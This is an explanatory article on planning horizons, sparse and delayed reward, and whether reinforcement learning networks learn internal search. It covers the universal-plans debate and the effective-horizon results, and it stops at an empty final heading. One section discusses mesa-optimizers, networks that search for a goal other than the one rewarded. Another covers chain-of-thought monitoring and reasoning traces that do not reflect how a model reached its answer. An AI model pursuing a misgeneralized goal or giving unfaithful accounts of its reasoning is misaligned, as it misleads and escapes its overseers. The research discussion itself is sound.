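# Long planning horizons, sparse rewards and the learning of internal search

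## What do planning horizon, sparse reward and internal search mean?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Many of the tasks people want these networks to do are long. A chess game takes dozens of moves and a software project takes thousands of small edits and commands, and often only the final result is scored. One view is that a network can't do well at such tasks unless it learns to plan, which means trying out courses of action internally before it acts. The opposing view is that training can produce well-tuned reactions that do the same job without planning. The disagreement depends on a few terms that researchers don't always use in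 the same way, and a small example is enough to define them.

### The key, the door and the treasure

In a simple example, an agent moves through an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall. The agent starts on one side and a treasure lies on the other. The only way through is a locked door, and the key is on the agent's side. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It picks up the key by stepping onto it, and can then open the door by stepping into the doorway. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the treasure, which ends the attempt, and no reward for anything else. The shortest route takes 20 moves: 7 to the key, 6 more to the door and 7 more to the treasure.

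Researchers use puzzles much like this one as a standard test. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DoorKey, from the MiniGrid collection of grid tasks. The agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. If it succeeds after t steps, it receives 1 − 0.9 × t/t_max, where t_max is the number of steps allowed, so faster successes earn more reward.

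The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. Here it consists of the agent's square and whether the agent holds the key, so there are at most 128 states. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action, and for this grid it could be a table listing one move for each state. Such a table is a *reactive policy*, which picks each action from the current situation without working out and comparing possible futures. A reactive policy can still be optimal. A *Markov decision process* is a task in which the current state and action alone determine the odds of what comes next. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), every finite Markov decision process has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so a table with a single best action per state always exists. For chess, that table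 would be far too large to store, and knowing that it exists does not help anyone find it.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state. If it saw only the squares in front of it, different places could look the same, and a good policy would need some memory of earlier observations. But a policy can use memory without planning. For example, a reactive policy can keep track of whether the agent has picked up the key.

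### How far ahead rewards count

Training aims at the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the expected return from a state, or from an action taken in that state. The treasure 20 steps away gives the starting square a value of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, when γ = 0.9, and about 0.82 when γ = 0.99.

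The usual measure of how far ahead rewards count is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. It is the sum of the weights on rewards, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so at γ = 0.9 earning 1 at every step forever gives the same return as earning 1 for ten steps with no discounting. Murphy also interprets it as how long the agent can expect to last, about 1/(1−γ) steps, if the task has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step. If each step takes a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. The measure is not a cutoff, since at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still counts for 35 percent of its value. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* lists both this measure and ln 2/ln(1/γ), the number of steps after which a reward counts half, which is roughly 7 for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99.

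The discount factor can change which policy is best. Suppose a coin worth 0.2 is next to the starting square, and taking it ends the attempt. At γ = 0.9 the coin has a discounted value of 0.18 and the treasure 0.12, so the best policy takes the coin. At γ = 0.99 the treasure has a much higher value than the coin, so the best policy goes for the treasure. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a less usual example, a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The return from that branch is 50γ − 50γ², and the best policy goes right only for intermediate values of γ, because low values discount the 50 too heavily and high values let the later loss nearly cancel it.

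Without the coin, however, γ hardly matters. At γ = 0.5, 1/(1−γ) is only 2 steps, yet an agent following the best policy still walks all 20 steps to the treasure because there is no other reward. This fails only at γ = 0 and γ = 1, as Murphy shows with a short line of squares and a reward of 1 at one end. When γ is 0, only the last move before the goal has any value. Every move has the same value at γ = 1 because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so it can't use the values to choose a direction.

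So 1/(1−γ) describes how a designer has weighted the rewards. It differs from the *nominal horizon*, the number of steps from the start of a task to its end or its reward, which is 20 on the shortest route here. It also does not measure how many moves an agent has to think ahead. The terms are easy to confuse. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models, uses "effective planning horizon" for 1/(1−γ), while *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" to describe how much lookahead a task requires.

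### Sparse reward and delayed reward

Reward is *sparse* when almost no course of action obtains it, and *delayed* when it arrives long after the actions that earned it. In the treasure grid, it is both. Only a tiny share of the 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible sequences of twenty moves end at the treasure, and the reward comes at least 13 moves after the step onto the key.

In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers often confuse sparse reward with delayed reward. In one of their illustrations, an agent makes several moves, but the first move alone determines whether it reaches a reward of 1. An agent that picks between its two actions at random succeeds half the time, so the reward is delayed but not sparse. The agent has to learn that the later moves made no difference. By contrast, if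 an agent is rewarded as soon as it opens a lock with ten thousand combinations, the reward is very sparse but immediate.

The survey also gives sparsity a formal measure. Take the probability distribution of the return Z from a state s, and compare it with the distribution once the action a is known as well. The gap between them, averaged over the states and actions that a policy π produces, shows how much the choice of action tells about the outcome. An environment is ε-information-sparse if no policy brings the average above ε:

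max over π of E[ D_KL( P(Z|s,a) ‖ P(Z|s) ) ] ≤ ε

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The definition takes the maximum over all policies, so it describes the best case. A network at the start of training is usually far from it. The network moves almost at random, and its return on the treasure grid is nearly always 0 whichever move it chooses, so its experience contains almost no information about which moves are good.

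Sparse reward is mainly a problem of exploration, because the agent must find the treasure by chance before it can learn from it. When the reward is delayed, the main problem is *credit assignment*, working out which earlier actions deserve credit for it. Many algorithms give more credit to actions that come shortly before the reward. On the grid, they credit the last few steps toward the treasure more than the step onto the key, although the key was just as necessary. The key also earns nothing under a policy that never goes on to the door. Pignatelli and colleagues propose a rough way to tell the two problems apart. Once the agent has had enough successful attempts, they attribute any further failure to credit assignment rather than exploration. They write that it is an open question how many successes are enough, and several common algorithms struggle to learn from a handful of isolated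 ones.

A designer can remove much of this difficulty by rewarding progress. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) uses a version of DoorKey that gives 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the door before a final reward of 1. It also gives small rewards for moving toward the current target. Adding such intermediate rewards is called *reward shaping*. On the treasure grid, rewards for the key and the door would make learning much easier without changing the 20-move route.

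### What counts as internal search

A *world model* is information that can be used to predict what each action would lead to in each situation. *Model-based* training gives the algorithm an explicit world model, and *model-free* training does not. Reinforcement learning researchers traditionally used "planning" only for systems that consult an explicit world model when they choose an action. That usage rules out planning in model-free networks by definition, so it is unhelpful for investigating whether they plan.

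Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed a looser test. A plan, for them, is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- these plans influence what it does.

A network can meet the conditions with any method of prediction. On the treasure grid, it would meet them if it represented the direct route to the door, predicted that the route ends at a lock, and turned toward the key for that reason. The 128-entry table also turns toward the key but meets none of the conditions. A network whose activity only predicts its own next moves fails because it evaluates nothing. A network that computes a good plan also fails if the plan has no effect on its actions. Bush and colleagues designed the conditions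 to test a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and concluded that the network met them.

Behavior alone cannot show whether a system searches internally, since the table and the planner walk the same 20 squares. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through options, such as plans or outputs, for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. When training produces such a network, the network is a *mesa-optimizer* and the training algorithm is the base optimizer. This standard is stricter than that of Bush and colleagues, which requires evaluation by consequences but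 no explicit objective, so a network could plan without clearly being a mesa-optimizer.

Search can happen in three places in a learned system, and finding it in one shows little about the others. Training is itself a search through possible settings of the weights for those that earn more reward. Some algorithms also plan with a world model during training, which researchers call background planning, but the resulting network may still be purely reactive. Search can also run inside the network each time it acts, and the term *internal search* refers only to this. Finally, a language model can search in the reasoning it writes out before it answers, often called its chain of thought. There it can propose an approach, find a fault in it and try another, with each written step becoming input for the next. Programs such as MuZero, a game-playing system, are a separate case because their engineers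 wrote a tree search by hand and ran it on top of the network. Their success shows that search helps in those games, but not that training would produce search by itself.

People can read a model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an imperfect opportunity to check AI systems for an intent to misbehave. But the text is not a transcript of the computation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics problems, found that correct answers often come with invalid written steps, and more often on harder problems. In those cases, the written steps cannot fully explain how the model got the answer right.

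AI safety researchers care about internal search because a network that searches may search for something other than what training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that had learned to look for red things would score just as well in training as one that had learned to look for doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it would skillfully navigate to the red objects. A reactive policy can also fail in new surroundings, but one that searches can find new, effective ways to reach the wrong goal, including extreme actions that never appeared in training. This argument assumes that a network that searches has coherent goals, but Hubinger and colleagues concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent goals.

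### Training difficulty and run-time computation

The difficulty of finding a good policy in training is easily confused with the amount of computation the finished policy needs each time it acts. On the treasure grid, a good policy is hard to find because random moves almost never reach the treasure, but it takes very little computation to run, since 128 table entries are enough.

Sokoban is closer to the opposite case. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the agent gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, gains 10 for completing the board and loses 0.01 per step. Feedback is fairly frequent, but the agent can only push boxes, not pull them, so one careless push can make the board unsolvable. Training used 900,000 different boards, and a table of moves for one board is useless on the next. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists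 believe it has no efficient general solution. The case for working out consequences during play is much stronger here because the boards vary and some moves are irreversible, not because reward is rare. An argument that long tasks make networks plan needs evidence that length increases the computation needed to choose an action, not just evidence that sparse or late reward slows training.

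## Why might long tasks be beyond a policy that only reacts?

The case for planning usually starts from the number of possible action sequences. An agent that chooses among A actions at each of T steps has A^T of them. With 10 actions and 50 steps, that is 10⁵⁰ sequences, and a billion training attempts would cover at most one in 10⁴¹. An agent facing a new long task has therefore almost certainly never tried the sequence it needs. On this view, training can't have stored the answer, so the agent must work it out on the spot. Trial and error won't help either if early mistakes are permanent. Hubinger and colleagues add that search is easier than training in such cases, because a network that searches only has to find a good action for the current task, whereas training has to find rules that work on every task the network will meet.

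The count is right, but a reactive policy stores one action per state, not whole sequences. Many sequences pass through the same states, so 128 entries were enough for the treasure grid.

### An optimal reaction always exists

The theorem that guarantees an optimal reactive policy for every finite Markov decision process has a fairly simple explanation. Let V\*(s) be the best return an agent can get from state s, and Q\*(s,a) the best return it can get after taking action a there. For tasks in which each action has one certain outcome, f(s,a), Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation between them as

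V\*(s) = max over a of Q\*(s,a)

Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV\*(f(s,a))

where r(s,a) is the immediate reward. The value of the next state already takes into account everything the agent could do afterwards. An agent that knew Q\* could therefore pick the action with the highest value and never consider a later step. How the agent got to s appears nowhere in the equations, so it doesn't need to remember that either.

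This leaves open what kind of computation the policy performs. In 1996, Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, described two ways to build such a policy for puzzles with a fixed goal. One is a table. For every state that is K moves from the goal, it lists a move to a state that is K − 1 moves away. Looking up a move is fast, but the table can be exponentially large. The other is a short program that runs a planner from scratch in every state and outputs only the first move of the shortest plan. The program is small, but each move can take exponential time. (It has to use the shortest plan. With a planner that returns just any valid plan, the agent could flip a switch on and off forever, because each new plan might begin by undoing the previous move.)

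The program and the table both choose actions from the current state alone and both reach the goal, but only the program searches each time it acts. So a reactive policy is always possible in principle. The argument for planning has to be that for long tasks such a policy would be too large or take too much training to find.

### The dispute over universal plans

Robotics researchers argued about the size of such policies in the 1980s. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed giving a robot a "universal plan" that specifies a reaction for each situation it might face. A conventional plan runs from one known starting point to the goal, and a single unexpected event can make it useless. A program could generate the universal plan in advance, and the robot would then use whichever part fitted the circumstances.

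Two years later, Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that the plan would usually be too big. Suppose the robot has *n* independent on-off sensors, so that it can face 2ⁿ situations, and *a* on-off motors. There are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) possible universal plans, but at most 16^g × (g+n)^(2g+a) different circuits with *g* logic gates. To have a circuit for every plan, *g* has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. With a single motor, these formulas give about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. Accepting approximately correct actions doesn't help much, because even deciding whether to act takes that many gates. Ginsberg also pointed out that a human chess player can plan one winning line and think again if the opponent does something odd, but a universal plan must contain a reply to every combination of moves, good or bad. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has made a related argument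 about plans too large to write down.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies only to arbitrary functions. The number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels, so the same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman expected action to have structure too.

Ginsberg's own example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. In one day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks shown to it. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the model stack and finds a spare block with the same letter. It moves any blocks on top of the spare to the table, one at a time, and then adds the spare to the copy. Then it moves its marker up one block and repeats. It never predicts or compares outcomes, and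 most of its memory is the positions of a few markers. Chapman ran it on 45 blocks, and its decision circuit of 152 gates correctly handles all of their roughly 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

The 152 gates don't include Blockhead's visual system, which finds the blocks and follows the markers. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors designed for that problem. Chapman answered that nearly all of Blockhead's visual operations are general ones that human vision also seems to have, although the program took its input directly from the simulation, not from images. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) found similar savings without a visual system. With N blocks there are about N^N states, but universal plans grew only as N³, because a rule about "block x" can apply to any block. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729.

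The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ginsberg accepted that an agent can prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, and Chapman accepted that many tasks require planning. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described stored reactions as a cache, which uses more memory to save time. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished policies that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. A neural network could use trained reactions in familiar situations and search in the rest.

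### When the stages of a task interact

Many long tasks have the kind of structure Chapman had in mind. Suppose an agent sets up office computers in ten stages, and each stage comes in four variants, such as four kinds of printer. The variants can combine into 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 tasks. If the right way to handle each variant doesn't depend on the other stages, 40 local rules, one for each variant, are enough for all of these tasks. A thousand random training tasks would cover less than 0.1 percent of the combinations, but the agent would practice each variant about 250 times. It could then complete new combinations without planning. Adding ten more stages would raise the number of tasks to about a trillion and the number of rules to 80.

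A policy that only reacts can still handle some interaction between stages. Suppose the stages share a budget of 100 units, and the agent learns each stage's variant only when it reaches that stage. The best choice then also depends on how much money is left, so the policy needs at most 10 × 4 × 101 = 4,040 rules. These rules are harder to learn because they must account for what the later stages are likely to cost, but the table is still small.

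A reactive policy has a much harder task if the agent must order all its parts in the first stage, can't return them, and needs a different order for each combination of variants. The policy could then need over a million different responses for the first stage alone. If returns were allowed, the agent could order something plausible and correct it later. If the right order were the sum of what each stage needs, a simple calculation would be enough. So a large number of combinations only causes trouble for a reactive policy when the stages interact in ways no short rule captures and the agent can't easily repair a wrong choice.

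Jonsson and Bäckström analyzed a puzzle with both features. In everyday terms, the agent has n switches and can set each one only once, to on or off. It succeeds when every lamp on a panel is lit, and it can light a lamp only if at least one of up to three particular switches is in the right position. Some lamps start lit, and which ones varies from puzzle to puzzle. Lighting the lamps is easy once the switches are right, but each switch can affect many lamps, so the agent can't choose the settings one at a time. This is a form of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science.

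Jonsson and Bäckström proved that no policy for this puzzle can keep both its size and its time per move growing only polynomially with the puzzle, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a large part of complexity theory, collapses. Computer scientists widely believe that it doesn't. The proof applies however the policy was produced, so better training can't remove this limit.

The theorem applies to search as much as to reaction, so it doesn't show that planning helps. A network with modest size and computation per move will fail on some of these puzzles whether it reacts or searches. Extreme length doesn't cause these failures, since every solvable puzzle has a solution of at most 8n³ + 2n moves, and most of those are the easy moves that light the lamps.

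A set of reactions can be enough to finish a task but not to do it in the best way. Blockhead copies any stack, but it clears blocks out of the way by putting them on the table, which may waste moves. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, showed that finding the shortest solution to a block-stacking problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds it (there is none if P ≠ NP). Jonsson and Bäckström also cite a 1994 result by Bart Selman that, under a similar assumption, no small and fast universal plan can always produce the shortest solution.

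### Simple rules that need complicated policies

Dong and colleagues found a more direct link between horizon and the size of a policy. Their example has two actions and a state s between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part, which in binary moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H = 1/(1−γ). The reward is about 1 when the first binary digit of s is 1 and about 0 otherwise.

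If we ignore carries, the agent's choice only determines whether the H-th digit of the next state is flipped. That digit reaches the front, where it affects the reward, H steps after the choice. The best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0. As s goes from 0 to 1, that digit alternates between 0 and 1, so a graph of the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 2,048 for H = 10 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for H = 100. A graph of how each action changes the state has at most three pieces, whatever H is.

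Dong and colleagues proved that any policy earning at least 92 percent of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A neural network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide to represent such a policy. If the network's output goes to a planner that looks k steps ahead, the network needs about 2ᵏ times fewer pieces. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) later proved a similar gap for a broad class of tasks. In these tasks, small circuits of fixed depth can represent the world's rules, but only exponentially large ones can represent Q\*.

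These results concern networks of fixed depth. The best policy in the digit example has a very short description. To read digit H + 1, a network can double s H times, dropping the whole-number part each time, and check whether the result is at least one half. A network with about one layer per doubling would not need to be wide. This procedure predicts where H repetitions of action 0 would lead, so it looks ahead in a sense, but it follows a single future instead of comparing the 2ᴴ possible ones. Dong and colleagues also considered networks with H layers that apply the equations for Q\* repeatedly. These networks could represent the answer but were hard to train, even on a toy problem.

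The example is contrived, so Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random tasks with a horizon of 10, in which the graph of each action's effect had at most four pieces. In 8.6 percent of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they deliberately generated tasks with more fluctuation, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 percent of them. They then chose one task whose best policy had 765 pieces and tried to solve it with a deep Q-network, a standard model-free method in which a neural network estimates Q\*. The network failed to get close to the best possible reward, even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million training attempts. Adding a planner that used a learned model of the task to look three steps ahead brought the reward close to the best possible.

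More realistic tasks gave weaker support. Dong and colleagues tried simulated humanoids, robot arms and a robot hand turning a cube, and found none where a large enough network failed to match the best known performance. Planning sped up learning but gave no advantage after long enough training. Zhu and colleagues did find that, in simulated robot tasks, networks approximated the world's rules more accurately than they approximated Q\*. But the rules can also be harder to approximate than Q\*. Predicting the picture on a television in the room would be very hard for a robot vacuum cleaner, but it can clean the floor well without doing so.

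### How training divides the work

Even when a small network could represent good reactions, training has to find them. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of when it would pay to build search into the network instead. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so that 10 bits narrow 1,024 options down to one. Training supplies P bits in total, and the environment has N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network can do x bits of search on each task it meets, but building that ability uses up f(x) bits of training. The rest is spread over all N kinds of task. Training then picks the amount of search that gives each task the most optimization:

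x\* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

The network can apply all of its search to the task at hand, so search isn't divided by N. Suppose, for illustration, that the budget P is 1000 and that an amount x of search uses f(x) = x² of it. The best x is then N/2, until search uses up the whole budget at about x = 31.6.

| Kinds of task (N) | Bits per task from training | Bits per task from search | Total |
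|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499.5 | 1 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 97.5 | 5 | 102.5 |
| 40 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

With two kinds of task, search supplies only 1 of 500.5 bits, so it is hardly worth having. With 40 kinds, it supplies 20 of 35 bits. More variety therefore makes search a larger share of the total, but the total itself falls, so the network does not become good at the tasks.

The formula doesn't include the number of steps. A task of 10,000 steps that is the same every time has N = 1, and training can tune the network's reactions to it. Length matters in this model only if longer tasks come in more distinct kinds, and they don't automatically do so. The office computers, for example, come in over a million combinations, but those combinations don't need completely different policies. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because one can divide an environment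 into instances at several levels.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest how length could matter when there is only one task. Writing out the route through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze stays the same size however long the route is. If training favors short descriptions, it might produce a network that searches, even if the network only ever sees one long maze. They concede that it is uncertain how strongly real training favors short descriptions. Training improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance. Limits on computation per action also favor reactions that training has worked out in advance. And a short program doesn't have to search, since following the left-hand wall gets an agent through many mazes.

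### The hash game

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a 2019 forum post by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, also made this argument, and readers challenged several of its assumptions. One thought it plainly false that building search takes the same effort, f(x), however varied the environment is, because efficient search relies on knowledge of the particular problem. Another pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, handled many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. A third objection was that search generalizes well only if the network can identify its options, predict their consequences and judge those consequences accurately.

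The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Some chess networks do play well without a hand-written search, though Shah accepted that adding one might improve a network. But he suspected that if a network learned something like tree search, a larger network with the same training would no longer need it.

Another participant answered with a game based on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into a string of 256 bits. Two players start from an empty string. On each turn, a player adds an A or a B to the string, and the function's output becomes the new string. After ten turns, the first player wins if the string's first bit is 1. Changing one letter changes the whole output unpredictably, so a player can't learn what good positions look like. Shah agreed that this was an exception and said the claim was meant for "realistic"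 tasks, a term he did not yet know how to define.

However, the game is small enough to memorize if it starts from an empty string. The first player can face only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 positions, so a table with 341 entries is enough to play it perfectly. The same participant suggested a version with one player and a random starting string, which would make the table impractically large. Shah later thought a network might learn to play even this version with some accuracy.

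In the one-player version, random moves win half the time. A player who computes the result of both options on the last turn wins three games in four, since either option may give a 1. Looking ahead over the last two turns raises this to 15 in 16, and over the last three to 255 in 256, which takes 14 hash computations. So the player needs search to win reliably, but only for the last few turns. The odds would be the same in a game of ten thousand turns, because every earlier move could be random.

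## How far ahead does a task really require an agent to look?

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) found that many of the tasks researchers use to test deep reinforcement learning are, like the hash game, long but need little lookahead. They wanted to explain why training succeeds on some tasks and fails on others of similar length.

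In a deterministic task, each action has one certain outcome, and here every attempt also starts from the same state. With A actions and T steps, the worst case is a task where only one of the A^T action sequences earns a reward. To have an even chance of finding it, an algorithm has to try about half of them, which takes about T × A^T/2 steps of practice. Most tasks are much easier, but the nominal horizon T doesn't show which ones.

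### Judging actions by random play

Their measure is based on a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy or GORP, which builds up a sequence of actions one at a time. To choose the next action, GORP does the following:

1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. It tries each sequence m times and finishes each attempt with random actions. These random endings are called rollouts.
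3. It averages the returns for each sequence.
4. It picks the first action of the sequence with the highest average and never reconsiders it.

Each attempt starts from the beginning, so GORP first replays the actions it has already chosen. It has T actions to choose and tries A^k sequences m times for each, and every attempt takes T steps. The total is T²A^k·m steps of practice. Let m_k be the smallest m for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. Laidlaw and colleagues then define the *effective horizon* H as

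H_k = k + log_A m_k

H = min over k of H_k

so that GORP needs T²A^H steps of practice with the best choice of k. For example, suppose there are 4 actions and GORP needs to look 3 steps ahead with 16 rollouts per sequence. Then H₃ = 3 + log₄16 = 5, because this takes as much practice as trying every five-step sequence once.

H therefore combines the depth k, which is the number of steps that GORP searches exhaustively, with log_A m_k, which reflects how many rollouts it needs to evaluate what comes after. Random play usually does badly at the task itself, but it only has to rank the next actions correctly. If the best action also has the highest average return under random play, k = 1 is enough.

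The number of rollouts depends on how clearly the best action stands out. Let Q be the average return after the best action, Δ the gap between that and the average for the next best action, and V\* the highest return possible. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

H_k ≲ k + log_A(Q·V\*/Δ²)

where Q and Δ assume k steps of lookahead followed by random play, and the bound uses the state on an optimal path where the ratio is largest.

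### One task, several ways of rewarding it

Suppose that each of T steps has exactly one right action, and that the agent earns 1 for getting every step right and nothing otherwise. After a right first action, random play succeeds with probability 1/A^(T−1). Q and Δ both equal this probability and V\* is 1, so the bound on H is about 1 + (T − 1) = T. The effective horizon is no shorter than the nominal one. GORP still only has to look one step ahead, because the right action has a higher average return than the wrong ones, but it needs an enormous number of rollouts to detect the difference.

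Now suppose the agent earns 1 for every right action until its first mistake. A right action followed by random play earns between 1 and 2 on average, and a wrong one earns 0. The ratio in the bound is at most 2T, so the bound grows only with the logarithm of T. In fact, one rollout per action is enough, because a wrong action never earns anything. So H is 1 however long the task is.

Laidlaw and colleagues then delay all of these rewards to the end of the attempt. GORP uses only the total return, so the effective horizon stays just as short. An earlier measure, the effective planning window, counts how many steps of reward an algorithm must consider to choose well. It rises from 1 to T when the rewards are delayed, although the task is no harder for GORP.

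The delayed reward works because it is a graded score. A final score of 37 means that the first 37 actions were right. If the agent received only a pass or fail mark then, H would return to about T. Rare reward therefore makes the task harder for GORP, but delay alone does not.

A long task can also have rewards spaced along the way. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 two-way choices and earns a reward of 1 each time it completes another ten without a mistake. GORP can try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of the next ten choices once each, so H is at most 10 and it needs about a billion steps of practice. If the only reward came at the end, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, sequences to search. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for some tasks with spaced rewards, no algorithm can beat GORP by more than a factor of about 2H.

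Their fourth example is the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The game has three actions, so the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of practice. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which reduces this to about 180 million. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms needed even fewer, each solving the task in under 1.5 million steps.

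In all of these tasks except the one with spaced rewards, k = 1 is enough. Deeper lookahead is necessary when random play makes a worse option look better. For example, suppose the agent can take an immediate reward of 0.75 and get nothing afterward, or follow a path on which only one exact sequence earns 1. The path's expected value under random play is 1/A^(T−1), and looking k steps ahead raises this to 1/A^(T−k), which is at most 0.5 when k < T. GORP therefore takes the 0.75 unless it looks all T steps ahead.

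### Reaching a goal before a deadline

This can't happen if the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal before a deadline. Random play sometimes reaches the goal after any action that leaves it reachable, and never does after the others. One step of lookahead is therefore enough, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that

H ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2T)/p)

where p is the lowest probability that random play reaches the goal after an action that leaves it reachable. In an empty five-by-five MiniGrid room with three actions and 100 steps, p is about 1/729, so H is at most 8.5. A more careful calculation puts it below 1.64.

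The treasure grid is a task of this kind if speed doesn't matter. Random play almost never reaches the treasure within 20 moves but usually does within 10,000. Raising the limit from 20 to 10,000 therefore reduces the effective horizon to about 1, even though it makes the task longer.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for language models that solve mathematics problems. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is treated as an action, and the final answer is marked right or wrong. Always choosing the token with the highest value under random play is then optimal. Those values are hard to estimate because random tokens almost never produce a correct solution, so the paper's training method relies on a pretrained model to find promising text. The method beat existing ones by 8.2 percentage points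 on the first attempt at competition problems.

### Results on 155 benchmark tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic tasks, to find out how common short effective horizons are. It has 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen video game benchmark and 33 from MiniGrid, with nominal horizons of 10 to 200 steps. A program listed every reachable state of each task, often millions of them, which let the researchers calculate the exact value of every action.

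In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent acts optimally if it always takes the action with the highest value under random play. The researchers trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm, for five million steps per task. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 tasks (77 percent), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29 percent). In those 15, a few steps of lookahead followed by random play were also enough to identify optimal actions.

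The researchers next ranked the tasks that PPO solved by how much practice it needed, and checked how well several theoretical formulas predicted the ranking. They also checked how well each formula predicted whether PPO would solve a task at all.

| Basis of the formula | Rank correlation with PPO's practice | Typical error (factor) | Accuracy in predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
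| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

The effective horizon predicts how much training PPO needs about as well as the results of another deep reinforcement learning algorithm do. The amounts of training that PPO and a deep Q-network need have a correlation of 0.77. The effective horizon also partly predicts how shaped rewards and pretrained policies change the amount of training needed.

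These tasks are short, partly because the researchers shortened some of them to keep the number of states manageable. They could not calculate H for full-length Atari games, so they ran GORP on seven of those games instead. It beat both deep learning algorithms in two games and one of them in three more.

### Tasks with uncertain outcomes

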